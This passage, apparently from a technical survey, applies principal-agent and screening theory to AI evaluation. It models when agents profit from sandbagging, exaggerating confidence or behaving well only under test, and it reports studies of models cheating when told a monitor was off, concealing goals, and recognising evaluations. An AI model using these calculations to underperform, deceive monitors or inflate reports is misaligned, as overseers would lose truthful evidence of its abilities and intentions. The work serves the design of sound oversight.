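The best share is √(*x*/*Y*), and it guarantees (√*Y* − √*x*)². With *Y* = 100 and *x* = 25, she should pay half the output, which guarantees her 25.

If the principal instead pays a bonus of 50 for any output of at least 80, the known action again leaves the agent with 25, assuming it reliably produces 100. But the agent may also have a costless action that produces 80 just over half the time and nothing otherwise. The agent would prefer that action, which would leave the principal with about 15 on average. A reward that jumps at a cutoff gives the agent a reason to aim only for the cutoff, which is a good argument against putting *rewards* into tiers when the agent may have unexpected ways to reach them.

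Letting agents choose from a menu of contracts doesn't help either. Carroll proves that a menu guarantees no more than the best single contract, so asking an agent what it can do doesn't improve the guarantee. However, *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that if the principal believes randomising protects her against the worst case, she can do strictly better by randomising over linear contracts than by offering the best single one, whenever that one pays the agent a positive share.

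The guarantee depends on there being a limit to the damage. AISI points out that Carroll's result rules out actions such as corporate sabotage, which could severely harm the principal, and that we shouldn't rule them out for AI agents. A small extension of the example shows how the guarantee fails. If the worst possible output is −*M* instead of zero, the best linear contract pays a share of *Y* + *M*, so the agent earns something merely by doing no damage. The guarantee becomes

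(√(*Y* + *M*) − √*x*)² − *M*.

| Worst possible damage, *M* | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 56 | about 0 |
| 100 | −16 |

Once the possible damage exceeds about 56, the principal can guarantee herself more by not using the agent, even though its known action would produce 100. The guarantee also shrinks if the agent might gain privately from an unwanted action. With *M* = 0, a possible private gain of *g* has the same effect as raising *x* by *g*, and the guarantee reaches zero when *g* is 75. Carroll warns that the model doesn't suit situations where the agent might be able to steal all the output.

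Permissions can restore the guarantee if they block the most damaging actions. If keeping an agent off the production servers cuts *M* from 100 to 10, the principal has a guarantee of 20 instead of a guaranteed loss. She can then use a share of output to govern the rest of the agent's behaviour. But she can block only the kinds of damage she has thought of, unless she blocks so much that the agent loses most of its use. AISI lists finding the best trade-off between the probability of harm and the model's usefulness as an open problem.

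## Deliberate underperformance on a noisy test

The analysis so far assumed that agents could hide their capability perfectly and lose nothing by it, so a principal had to flatten any part of a schedule that gave stronger agents less access. On a real test, an agent that holds back can't be sure of its score and usually gives something up. A schedule that gives stronger agents less access can then work, although it sometimes works better with a worse test.

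### The agent's choice

In the running example, suppose scores below *k* bring the looser of two tiers. An agent with capability *c* shows a performance *x*, which can't exceed *c*. It gains *G* from the looser tier and loses *κ* for each unit of ability it withholds. The cost might be a missed reward for high scores, customers who conclude that the agent is weak, or the risk of getting caught. That last risk can be small, because Mahran proves that no evaluator who sees only behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. The agent's average payoff is

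*G*Φ((*k* − *x*)/*τ*) − *κ*(*c* − *x*).

Withholding slightly more raises the chance of the looser tier at the rate φ((*k* − *x*)/*τ*)/*τ*. It pays only where *G* times that rate is more than *κ*. The bell curve φ is never higher than 0.399, so if

*τ* ≥ 0.399*G*/*κ*,

no agent hides anything, whatever its capability and wherever the cutoff is.

With a more accurate test, withholding pays near the cutoff, where a small change in performance makes a large difference to the chance of the looser tier. An agent that hides goes past the cutoff and stops where the extra chance is no longer worth the extra cost:

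*x* = *k* − *τz*, with *z* = √(2 ln(*G*/(*κτ*√(2π)))).

It compares its payoff there with its payoff from doing its best, and takes the better one.

Let *G* = 1, *κ* = 0.5, *k* = 0 and *c* = 1. At *τ* = 0.4 the formula gives *x* ≈ −0.47. Withholding 1.47 units lowers the agent's payoff by 0.74 but raises its chance of the looser tier from under 1% to 88%, which more than makes up for the loss. At *τ* = 0.8 the same drop in performance would raise the chance only from 11% to 72%. That gain is worth 0.62, less than the 0.74 lost, so the agent does its best.

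| Noise *τ* | Performance shown by an agent with *c* = 1 | Its chance of the looser tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.33 | 95% |
| 0.4 | −0.47 | 88% |
| 0.5 | −0.48 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 11% |

This agent switches abruptly from hiding its capabilities to performing fully at *τ* ≈ 0.60. Between about 0.60 and 0.80, only agents closer to the cutoff still hide theirs.

At *τ* = 0.4, the 58% of agents with capabilities between −0.47 and 1.29 all perform at −0.47. Weaker agents do their best because they are already far enough below the cutoff. Agents above 1.29 also do their best, because the loss from underperforming grows with the amount withheld and, for them, would exceed the value of the looser tier. A principal can't count on the strongest agents to reveal their capabilities if *κ* is small, because the upper limit rises quickly as *κ* falls.

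### When a more accurate test tells the principal less

Suppose the principal wants to restrict only agents with a capability above 0 and sets the cutoff at 0. The table compares the two tests.

| | *τ* = 0.8 | *τ* = 0.4 if nobody hid | *τ* = 0.4 with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted among agents above 0 | 79% | 88% | 29% |
| Restricted among agents below 0 | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| Agents in the wrong tier | 21% | 12% | 38% |

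Halving the noise would cut the errors from 21% to 12% if agents kept doing their best. But they don't, and the errors rise to 38%. The evaluator could use what she knows about how the agents behave to guess from their scores which side of 0 each one is on. She would still get about 33% wrong, because the less noisy test has led most of the agents she wants to tell apart to perform identically.

If she wants to estimate each agent's capability, rather than just tell whether it is above or below 0, the two tests are about equally good. Her mean squared error is 0.37 with the accurate test and 0.39 with the noisy one, because the accurate test still measures the weakest and strongest agents well. The error would be 0.14 if no agent hid its capability.

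Accuracy does no harm under a rising schedule, where no agent gains by holding back, although training can still inflate the scores. It also does no harm if agents lose enough by hiding their capabilities. At *τ* = 0.4, either doubling *κ* to 1 or halving *G* makes every agent do its best. One way to reduce *G* is to make the stricter tier less restrictive.

If the principal can't change the stakes, she can lower the cutoff. At *τ* = 0.4, agents hide their capability only if it is less than 1.29 above the cutoff. If she moves the cutoff to −1.29, every agent above 0 does its best and gets restricted. Most agents below 0 perform at −1.76 and have an 88% chance of getting the looser tier. Only about 6% of all agents then end up in the wrong tier, fewer than if nobody hid. This happens because only agents below 0 find the necessary underperformance worthwhile.

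However, this approach depends on knowing *κ*. If she believes *κ* is 0.5 but it is really 0.25, agents as strong as 1.85 will hide, and the lower cutoff will restrict only about 11% of the agents above 0. The approach is also wasteful, since it makes harmless agents perform badly to prove they are harmless.

### Choosing how strongly a score counts

Tian studies a principal who can't change the test but can choose how much the score will affect the agent later. An agent with capability *c* shows a performance *a* between 0 and *c*, which the test measures without error. Holding back costs the agent (*c* − *a*)²/2. With probability *ω* the principal uses the score, and the agent is then deployed with probability *d*₀ − *νa*, so a better performance makes deployment less likely. Otherwise she ignores the score and deploys the agent with probability *d*₀. If deployment is worth *V* to the agent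 and it discounts the future by a factor *δ*, its average payoff is

−(*c* − *a*)²/2 + *δV*(*d*₀ − *ωνa*).

Its best performance is

*a* = max{*c* − *δVων*, 0}.

The agent hides more of its capability if it values deployment more, if it is more patient, if deployment depends more strongly on the score, or if the principal is more likely to use the score. It does its best only if the score has no effect on its future.

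Take *c* = 1, *δ* = 0.9, *V* = 2, *ν* = 0.4 and *d*₀ = 0.9.

| Chance that the score counts, *ω* | Performance | Chance of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 77% |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 79% |

The principal wants to deploy strong agents less often, but once *ω* exceeds about 0.7, relying more on the score makes her *more* likely to deploy this one. The agent responds by underperforming more, which outweighs the effect of her greater reliance on the score.

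Tian's agent always hides a little of its capability, whereas the agent in the running example stops hiding altogether if the test is noisy enough. There are two reasons for the difference. First, the loss from underperforming in Tian's model grows with the square of the amount withheld, so the agent loses almost nothing by withholding a little. In the running example it loses *κ* for every unit withheld. Second, the chance of deployment in Tian's model falls in a straight line as the score rises, so adding random error to the score wouldn't change the agent's incentives. In the running example, noise discourages hiding because it blurs a sharp cutoff.

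The principal in Tian's model could also correct for the hiding. Every agent that performs above zero withholds the same amount, *δVων*, so she could add that amount to each score. She can't do this if agents value deployment differently. For example, with *ω* = 1 and the other numbers as above, an agent with *c* = 1.30 that values deployment at 3 and an agent with *c* = 0.58 that values it at 1 both perform at 0.22.

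Tian distinguishes the accuracy of a test from how the principal uses it. A more accurate test never hurts a principal who can commit to ignoring some of its information, because she can always recreate the less accurate one. With *τ* = 0.4, she could add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.69 to each score before assigning the tier. Agents would then face the same incentives as at *τ* = 0.8 and do their best, and she would still have the accurate scores for purposes that don't affect the agents.

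She could also use the scores half the time and give everyone the looser tier otherwise. That halves the gain from hiding, which at *τ* = 0.4 is just enough to make every agent do its best. An agent with *c* = 1 would be restricted half the time, compared with 12% of the time if she always used the scores. In both schemes, though, she has to leave some agents unrestricted despite good evidence that they are dangerous, and agents will hide if they doubt that she will do so.

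### Hiding the test from the agent

An agent that can't tell a test from real work can't underperform only on the test. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyzes what a principal can gain from this when an agent hides its aims rather than its ability. The agent faces the same choice between a good and a bad action in each test and in deployment. If the principal deploys the agent, she gains *W* from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one. An aligned agent has the same payoffs as the principal, while a misaligned agent gains *R* from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. All payoffs are zero if the agent isn't deployed, and actions in tests don't directly affect payoffs.

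If a misaligned agent recognises the tests, it behaves well in all of them and misbehaves once deployed, so testing is useless. Suppose instead that the principal makes tests look like real work and restarts the agent from the same state each time, so that it remembers nothing. Wherever it is, it has to choose the good action with the same probability *p*. If the principal runs *N* tests and deploys only agents that pass them all, a misaligned agent's average payoff is

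*p*^*N* × (*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*).

If it always behaves badly, it is never deployed, and if it always behaves well, it gains nothing from deployment. Its best choice is in between:

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

An agent that deliberately underperforms behaves better when it faces more tests, but more tests also give the principal more chances to catch it. The second effect is always larger, so the agent's chance of passing keeps falling as the number of tests grows.

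| Number of tests | Misaligned agents that pass, *R* = 1 | Misaligned agents that pass, *R* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 24% |
| 20 | almost none | 5% |

Chen and colleagues call this the *screening* effect. Tests also have a *disciplining* effect, because even a misaligned agent that passes them will sometimes behave well in deployment in case it is still being tested. A principal can rely mainly on this second effect by tolerating some bad actions in the tests. If she sets the share of good actions required for deployment slightly below *R*/(*R* + 1), a misaligned agent will behave just well enough to pass. With *R* = 9 and many tests, it then behaves well in nearly 90% of cases, both in tests and in deployment. It won't go above 90%, because deployment would then have negative value for it.

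Discipline is better than screening if *R* is greater than 1/*W*. Otherwise even the best-behaved misaligned agent does too much harm to be worth deploying, and the principal should screen.

Suppose 20% of agents are misaligned, *R* = 9 and *W* = 1. With perfect screening, the principal deploys only the aligned 80%, so she earns 0.80 per agent. With maximal discipline, she deploys every agent and earns 0.96 per agent. Whether she can achieve this higher payoff depends on whether she can commit to her rule.

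| Most the principal can earn | She can commit | She can't commit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent forgets earlier tests | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Agent remembers, but the number of tests is random | 0.96 | 0.60 |

Suppose the deployer cannot commit in advance to how she will act on test results. If a misaligned agent behaved well enough to be worth deploying, she would deploy it whatever the tests showed, so it would have no reason to behave well. In equilibrium, it behaves just well enough to leave her indifferent between deploying it and not, which in this example means behaving well half the time. She gets the same payoff as from perfect screening, and in this example she needs only two tests.

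Whether the agent remembers its tests matters much more when the principal can't commit. She can still keep an agent with memory guessing by drawing the number of tests at random. But the draw will sometimes require her to deploy an agent when she knows a misaligned one would misbehave. She won't want to follow through, and because the agent knows this, the tests are worthless. She earns 0.60, the same as if she deployed every agent untested. If the agent forgets its tests, screening works even if the principal always does what seems best at the time.

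The agent may notice clues about whether it is being tested or deployed. Chen and colleagues prove that screening still becomes perfect with enough tests, provided every clue the agent sees in deployment also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. That may take many tests, though. Suppose *R* = 1, and real work always has a feature that only one test in 20 reproduces. A misaligned agent will behave perfectly whenever the feature is missing. With 20 tests, about 36% of misaligned agents pass, and it takes about 100 tests to reduce that to 3%. If no test has the feature, all misaligned agents pass.

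The scheme also needs tasks that the principal can simulate well and grade accurately, and that do no harm when the agent fails them in a test. Chen and colleagues expect that the most economically valuable tasks will often not meet these conditions, because they involve long plans that are hard to simulate and judge. They also warn that repeatedly running an agent with altered memories may be unethical if AI systems have welfare.

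### Do models underperform when high scores carry penalties?

A model that underperforms when told to has shown that it is able to, but only underperformance without instruction is evidence that it would do so on its own. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) draws this distinction between two earlier findings. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models can underperform selectively when instructed, and Meinke and colleagues reported strategic underperformance as part of spontaneous scheming.

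*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiments with instructions. In one, the researchers told DeepSeek V3.1 to maximise its score on coding tasks that no correct program could fully pass, and a monitor would fail it if it cheated. When told in the prompt that the monitor was down, the model cheated in 16% of attempts, rising to 58% after the researchers trained it on invented documents that made this claim more believable. When told that the monitor was active, it never cheated, before or after the training.

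Another of their tests had the same pattern. They gave the model Kimi K2.6 the sole goal of selling subscriptions, told it to conceal that goal when monitored, and had a customer ask about drawbacks. When a memo said that monitoring was off, the model withheld the drawbacks in only 11% of runs. When it disclosed them, it usually gave oversight or a suspected trap as its reason. After training that made the memo credible, it withheld them in 90% of runs. These results fit an agent that responds to what it believes is at stake, but the experimenters supplied the goals. The models were also hiding bad behaviour rather than ability, though hiding either one depends on adapting to an observer.

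Models instructed to underperform are hard to catch, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which a team tried to distinguish models trained to underperform from harmless decoys. The team classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once it could also train them.

There is less evidence that models underperform spontaneously. Before using instructions, Haroen and colleagues tested whether any of 13 open-weight reasoning models would hide bad behaviour on their own when they suspected oversight. None did so reliably. The models either refused to misbehave out of honesty, or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were being tested.

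*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that cues about an evaluation's consequences can lead a model to underperform even if nobody trained it to deceive. On coding tasks, however, models stated an intention to underperform and then wrote correct code anyway. Code has to run, which may make it harder to fail in a controlled way. If so, how hard it is for a model to hide its capabilities depends on the kind of task.

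*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that, in Apollo Research's tests before the model's release, GPT-5 would deliberately underperform to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. Its deceptive tendencies were weaker overall than those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and depended significantly on how strongly the instructions stated a goal. A model can therefore underperform in such a test without being told to, though the prompt may still give it a reason to.

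These results make it reasonable to plan for sandbagging when a model has a strong goal and has information that a high score threatens that goal, but they don't show how often that happens in ordinary evaluations. A principal could estimate *G*/*κ* by varying the penalty for a high score and seeing where performance starts to drop.

### Do models recognise tests?

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent measurements of how well models can tell evaluations from real use, in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about where each came from. They chose the questions separately for each model because a fixed set can understate some models' ability. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so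 guessing gives 0.5.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. On an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts by Needham and colleagues, the top scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents working on tasks.

Some of what models detect may have little to do with testing. All the models tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings, and Li and colleagues had to correct for this.

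OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limits of the company's alignment tests. It separates reasoning about how a response will be graded or monitored from acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of six models differ between tests and real use, though the models seldom mention the difference.

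Anthropic's findings are similar. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that the model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors did. Anthropic responded by trialling the model inside the company and using test environments that it believed the model couldn't tell from real use, and the results looked good. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that this earlier model could often recognise an evaluation without saying so. How often a model mentions a test is therefore only a lower bound on how often it notices one.

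An agent that can recognize tests loses less by hiding its ability. Suppose it would lose 0.5 for each unit of ability it withheld in all its real work, and nothing for withholding it in tests. If it can't tell tests from real work, it has to hold back in both, so *κ* = 0.5. With an AUROC of 0.89, it could classify about 81% of tests and 81% of real tasks correctly, assuming its ratings are normally distributed with equal spread. If it holds back only on what looks like a test, it withholds 0.19 units at work for every 0.81 it takes off its test performance, and *κ* drops to about 0.12. With *G* = 1, making every agent do its best would then take *τ* ≥ 3.3. The test's reliability would be at most about 8%, so its scores would reveal little about ability.

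This rough estimate may overstate the problem. The models in *EvalDetectBench* were asked to judge transcripts, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether models check for signs of a test during a task without being asked, or change their behavior when they judge that they may be in one.

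## Letting agents choose their test or state their own ability

A developer often knows more about its agent than a test will show, for instance from private trials that went badly. The principal can use that knowledge by offering several combinations of test, entry cost and permission, and noting which one the developer picks. She can also ask the developer how likely the agent is to succeed and reward accurate answers.

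### Paying to enter a test

Suppose a permission is worth *R* to an agent, and entering the test for it costs *F*. The agent gains on average by entering if its chance of passing, times *R*, is more than *F*. If a weak agent passes 5% of the time and a strong one 80%, then only the strong agent gains by entering when *F* is between 5% and 80% of *R*.

In the running example, an agent passes with probability Φ((*c* − *k*)/*τ*), so the agents that enter are those with

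*c* > *k* + *τ* × Φ⁻¹(*F*/*R*).

With *τ* = 0.5 and a cutoff of 1, about 19% of agents pass if entry is free, and a third of those have a capability below 1. If entry costs half the prize, only agents with a capability above 1 enter, and about 12% of all agents pass. An easier test with a higher entry cost does better still. With a cutoff of 0 and a cost of 97.7% of the prize, the same agents enter and nearly all of them pass.

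This works only if agents know their own capability. An agent at 0.5 that believes it is at 1.5 would enter either test. It would pass the hard one 16% of the time and the easy one 84% of the time.

The burden must also fall on whoever decides to enter. If that is the developer, the principal can use a fee, a deposit, a demanding audit or a long wait. If the model decides, these may not affect its choice. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) point out in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that a principal can't charge an agent that has no budget and whose training has already fixed its rewards. A developer could instead penalise failed requests during training, or limit the number of requests so that a failed one uses up something the model needs for its task. Either method works only if the model's behaviour responds to the penalty or the limit.

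Reputation is another substitute. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) considers AI agents that hire other AI agents. The protocols they use describe how to call a skill but not how often it works, so a reliable provider and an unreliable one can publish the same advertisement. Callers then trust both equally, and the reliable provider gets no return on what it spends to be reliable. Economists call this a market for lemons, after Akerlof's analysis of markets where only the seller knows the quality.

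Mittal proposes that callers set tasks whose answers they already know, that independent parties publish test results others can reproduce, and that providers optionally stake money or reputation on their claims. Callers can tell honest providers from dishonest ones if a provider would lose more than it gained by keeping up a false claim.

Suppose a reliable provider is wrong 9% of the time and an unreliable one 40%, and the caller catches half of all wrong answers. If providers forfeit their stake when caught, the reliable one loses 4.5% of its stake on average and the unreliable one loses 20%. A stake between 5 and 22 times the gain from making the claim therefore attracts only the reliable provider. Mittal's argument is conceptual, with no new measurements. It also assumes that providers keep the same identity long enough to build up a history.

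### A menu of hypothesis tests

Stakes of this kind work only if someone eventually finds out whether the agent was right. A drug regulator often has only the trial result, but the cost of the trial can still deter companies with ineffective drugs. If an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing, a company that knows its drug is ineffective won't run the trial if it costs more than 5% of the profit from approval.

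*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) credits Tetenov with an early analysis of this link between the rate of false approvals and the ratio of cost to profit. Starting in 2022, Bates and co-authors developed the analysis as principal–agent hypothesis testing. Related work added risk-averse agents, uncertain rewards and control of wrongful refusals. These studies mostly gave every applicant the same test, whereas Shi and colleagues offer a menu of tests.

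Suppose an agent is either adequate, with *c* = 1, or inadequate, with *c* = 0, and *τ* = 0.5. Nobody knows which, but some developers are 80% sure that their agent is adequate and others only 40% sure. As before, a wrong approval does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. If the principal knew how sure each developer was, the error-cost rule would set the cutoff at 0.70 for the confident developers and 1.15 for the doubtful ones. She doesn't know, so she offers a test with each cutoff and charges a different fee for each. Approval is worth 100 to every developer.

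| | Strict test: cutoff 1.15, fee 15 | Lenient test: cutoff 0.70, fee 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate agents that pass | 38% | 73% |
| Inadequate agents that pass | 1% | 8% |
| Confident developer's chance of passing | 31% | 60% |
| Confident developer's average profit | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| Doubtful developer's chance of passing | 16% | 34% |
| Doubtful developer's average profit | 0.9 | −4.1 |

Switching from the strict test to the lenient one raises the confident developer's chance of approval by 29 percentage points and the doubtful developer's by only 18. With any surcharge on the lenient test between 18 and 29, the confident developer therefore chooses the lenient test and the doubtful one chooses the strict test. If half the developers are of each kind, the principal gains about 0.27 per agent from the menu, in units of the benefit from a correct approval, compared with 0.22 from the best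 single cutoff, 0.95.

Shi and colleagues show how to build such a menu for any number of developer types. Let *q* be the probability a developer assigns to its agent being inadequate. For a given test, let *t* be the probability that an inadequate agent passes and *P* the probability that an adequate one does.

1. For each *q*, choose the test that would be best if *q* were known.
2. Decide how much profit each developer should make on average, as a smooth curve *V*(*q*). The curve must fall as *q* rises, get steadily flatter, and never go below zero.
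3. Set the prize for each test at *R* = −*V*′(*q*)/(*P* − *t*), where *V*′ is the slope of the curve.
4. Set the fee at *F* = *R* × (*qt* + (1 − *q*)*P*) − *V*(*q*).

For any one combination of test, prize and fee, a developer's average profit plotted against *q* is a straight line. Step 3 gives that line the same slope as the curve *V*(*q*) at the intended *q*, and step 4 makes it touch the curve there. Because the curve falls and flattens, it lies above the line everywhere else, so a developer that picks a combination meant for someone else earns less on average than the *V*(*q*) it would get from its own. Shi and colleagues prove that every menu that fully separates developers has this form, with an equivalent condition when there are only a few kinds of developer.

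In the example, the lenient test's line is 34.6 − 64.5*q* and the strict test's is 23.2 − 37.1*q*. They cross at *q* = 0.42, and the strict line reaches zero at 0.62. Developers with other beliefs therefore sort themselves too. Those with *q* below 0.42 take the lenient test, those between 0.42 and 0.62 take the strict one, and those above 0.62 take neither. The principal doesn't need to know how many developers there are of each kind.

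The principal can make the extra cost of offering a menu instead of a single test as small as she likes. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a company that considers its own proposal 80% likely to be ineffective pays 1.3 for a very strict test with a prize of 100. By their formulas, the cheapest menus give a company that puts this chance at 50% a much easier test, with a fee of about 3.2 and a prize of only 13. This second company would earn about 1.4 on average from either test, so it barely cares which one it takes. That keeps the menu cheap, but a small misjudgement could lead the company to choose the wrong test, so a principal who wants dependable choices has to leave developers more profit.

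A regulator often can't set the prize, because the market determines what approval is worth. With one prize for all, only one smooth profit curve works, and only while relaxing the test helps adequate agents more than inadequate ones. In the example, this condition holds for cutoffs above 0.5. The principal would want a cutoff below 0.5 only for developers more than 90% sure of their agents, so she can't match the test to those developers' exact confidence.

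The principal must know how often adequate and inadequate agents pass each test, but she doesn't have to observe whether a given agent is adequate. Developers must also be unable to influence the result. Shi and colleagues have in mind preregistered experiments or data that an outsider verifies. Deliberate underperformance breaks this condition. If dangerous agents can fail a hacking test at will, they can earn the "harmless" result as often as harmless agents do. *P* then equals *t*, and no combination of prizes and fees can separate the two groups.

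### How much to investigate

The menu above fixes a test for each kind of developer in advance. In *Coarse Screening*, the seller hears each buyer's claim and then decides how thoroughly to investigate. Sun and Zhang prove that three outcomes are enough when the seller decides both whether to sell and what to charge. They also work out which buyers are worth investigating.

Without any investigation, a seller should serve only buyers whose *virtual value* is positive. This is what a buyer would pay, minus the profit the seller has to give up on keener buyers, who could pretend to be this one. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a buyer with value *θ* has a virtual value of 2*θ* − 1, so the seller turns away everyone below 0.5. With investigation available, buyers fall into three regions around that point:

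- Far from it, the right decision is clear, and the seller doesn't investigate.
- Closer to it, one of the two decisions is in doubt, and a pass-fail test is enough.
- In a narrow band around it, both decisions are in doubt, and a test with three outcomes can be worthwhile.

The seller divides the likelihood of the evidence if the buyer wants the good slightly more than claimed by its likelihood if the claim is honest. Before any investigation, this ratio is 1. She delivers the good if the ratio stays below one cutoff and charges the maximum if it rises above another. Investigating is worthwhile if evidence she can afford could move the ratio from 1 past a cutoff, and a third outcome can help if both cutoffs can be reached.

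The boundaries therefore depend on how far the buyer is from the point of zero virtual value and on what evidence costs. When evidence is expensive, doubling its cost roughly halves the width of the investigated region. Cheaper evidence also makes each test more decisive. In one case calculated from Sun and Zhang's formulas, with a cutoff at 1, the two outcomes of a pass-fail test have ratios of 0.63 and 1.72, and halving the cost of evidence moves them to 0.43 and 3.19.

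Sun and Zhang turn this into a menu of three service levels. Some buyers pay a posted price and face no checks. Others pay a fee to take a pass-fail test, and those who pass get the fee back and a discount. Borderline buyers take a test that can also end in an intermediate result. A platform for AI agents could copy this menu by giving supervised access to agents that get the intermediate result.

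The third outcome may matter less than the theory allows. It appears in Sun and Zhang's example with two types of buyer, but in their optimised calculation with 80 types, no test had more than two outcomes. It also depends on *limited liability*, meaning that payments can't go below zero or above a fixed maximum. If an AI model can't pay anything, the principal decides only what permission to grant, and by the same counting argument a pass-fail test is enough. In Sun and Zhang's model, the seller never observes a buyer's true value, only the evidence, which the buyer can't alter.

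### When stated confidence decides approval

If the principal does learn outcomes, she can ask the agent how likely it is to succeed and score the answer afterwards. Let *p* be the agent's true chance of success and *r* the chance it reports. The *Brier score* penalises the squared difference between *r* and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average penalty is

(*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

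which is smallest when *r* = *p*. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if an honest report, and only an honest report, gives the best average score.

Now suppose the principal also uses the report to decide whether the agent may act. Let *β* be the weight the agent puts on its score and *γ* the value it puts on approval. Leaving out the part that the report can't change, its average payoff is

−*β*(*r* − *p*)² + *γ* × (chance of approval after reporting *r*).

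An exaggeration of size *ε* carries a penalty of only *βε²*. If the chance of approval rises smoothly with the report, the gain is proportional to *ε*, so a small enough exaggeration always benefits the agent.

Lovén and Tarkoma credit Boutilier with identifying the basic conflict and add that the principal makes it worse by pursuing her own interests. Under the Brier score, if approval rose linearly with the report, all agents would exaggerate by the same amount except near the ends of the scale, and she could subtract the exaggeration. But a linear rule gives some approval to agents she wants to refuse and withholds some from agents she wants to approve, so her best rule is never linear as long as perfect screening is possible.

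In Lovén and Tarkoma's running example, approving an agent is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 0.4, and *γ*/*β* = 0.09. An agent will exaggerate its chance by up to √0.09 = 0.3 to get approved, so setting the bar at 0.4 would let in every agent whose true chance is at least 0.1. Lovén and Tarkoma therefore raise the bar to 0.7, which they call the *reserve*.

| True chance of success | With a bar of 0.4 | With a bar of 0.7 |
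|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | reports 0.05, refused | reports 0.05, refused |
| 0.20 | reports 0.40, approved | reports 0.20, refused |
| 0.39 | reports 0.40, approved | reports 0.39, refused |
| 0.50 | reports 0.50, approved | reports 0.70, approved |
| 0.80 | reports 0.80, approved | reports 0.80, approved |

If agents' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bar of 0.4 loses a quarter of the benefit of perfect screening. The bar of 0.7 loses none of it, even though half the agents it admits exaggerate.

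The same remedy works for every strictly proper score. The principal sets the bar at the report where an agent right at her break-even point would lose as much from exaggerating as it would gain from approval. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the bar in this example would be about 0.61. The bar doesn't depend on how common each kind of agent is, but it does depend on *γ*/*β*. If the true ratio were 0.16, agents would exaggerate by up to 0.4, and the bar of 0.7 would admit every agent from 0.3 up.

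The chance of approval can rise gradually with an agent's report instead of jumping at an abrupt bar. In the example, it could rise in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at 0.7, and every agent would get the same result as with an abrupt bar. No rule whose steepest slope is gentler than that line's screens perfectly, but the loss is tiny if the slope is only slightly too gentle.

If the prize is too large, some agents below the break-even point would claim to be certain of success. In this example, that happens when *γ*/*β* is above 0.36. At a ratio of 0.49, the principal could approve claims of certainty 73% of the time and refuse everyone else. That lowers the expected prize enough to keep out agents below 0.4, but some good agents are refused too. The logarithmic score avoids the problem in theory, because its penalty for failing after claiming certainty is infinite.

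Exaggeration still harms anyone else who relies on the reports. If agents' chances of success are spread evenly, those that report exactly 0.7 succeed only 55% of the time on average. The principal could get honest reports by charging each approved agent *γ*, which would cancel the agent's gain from approval. This resembles the surcharge on the lenient test in the menu. But Lovén and Tarkoma show that the charge wouldn't improve her decisions where a reserve exists, and an agent without a budget can't pay it.

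Their payoff formula applies the score whether or not the principal approves the request, so she needs an outcome even for actions she refuses. She can get one for a proposed code fix by running it in a sandbox, but usually not for a business deal that never happened. If refused requests scored zero and nothing else changed, an agent would seek approval only if its whole average Brier penalty, including the *p*(1 − *p*) that even an honest agent incurs, were at most 0.09. Only agents with at least a 90% chance of success would ask, so the effective bar would rise from 0.7 to 0.9.

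### The behavioral credibility trilemma

An agent that can't honestly clear the bar might also propose a different action. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) consider an agent with three goals: choosing the most useful action, stating its true chance of success, and always getting approval. They prove that the agent can't fully achieve all three if the most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the bar.

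Suppose a coding agent could rewrite a module, with a 50% chance of success, or make a less useful patch, with a 90% chance. Approval requires a stated chance of at least 70%. The agent can propose the rewrite honestly and be turned down, get it approved by falsely claiming a 70% chance, or honestly propose the patch and settle for the less useful change.

The impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honest report below the bar can't clear it. The condition for exaggerating is more informative. Under the Brier score, an agent that sticks with the most useful action exaggerates when

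*w*ₐ × *R* > *w*ₛ × (bar − *p*)²,

where *R* is the reward for the task, *w*ₐ is the weight on acting without supervision and *w*ₛ the weight on accuracy. A more rewarding task therefore tempts the agent to exaggerate more.

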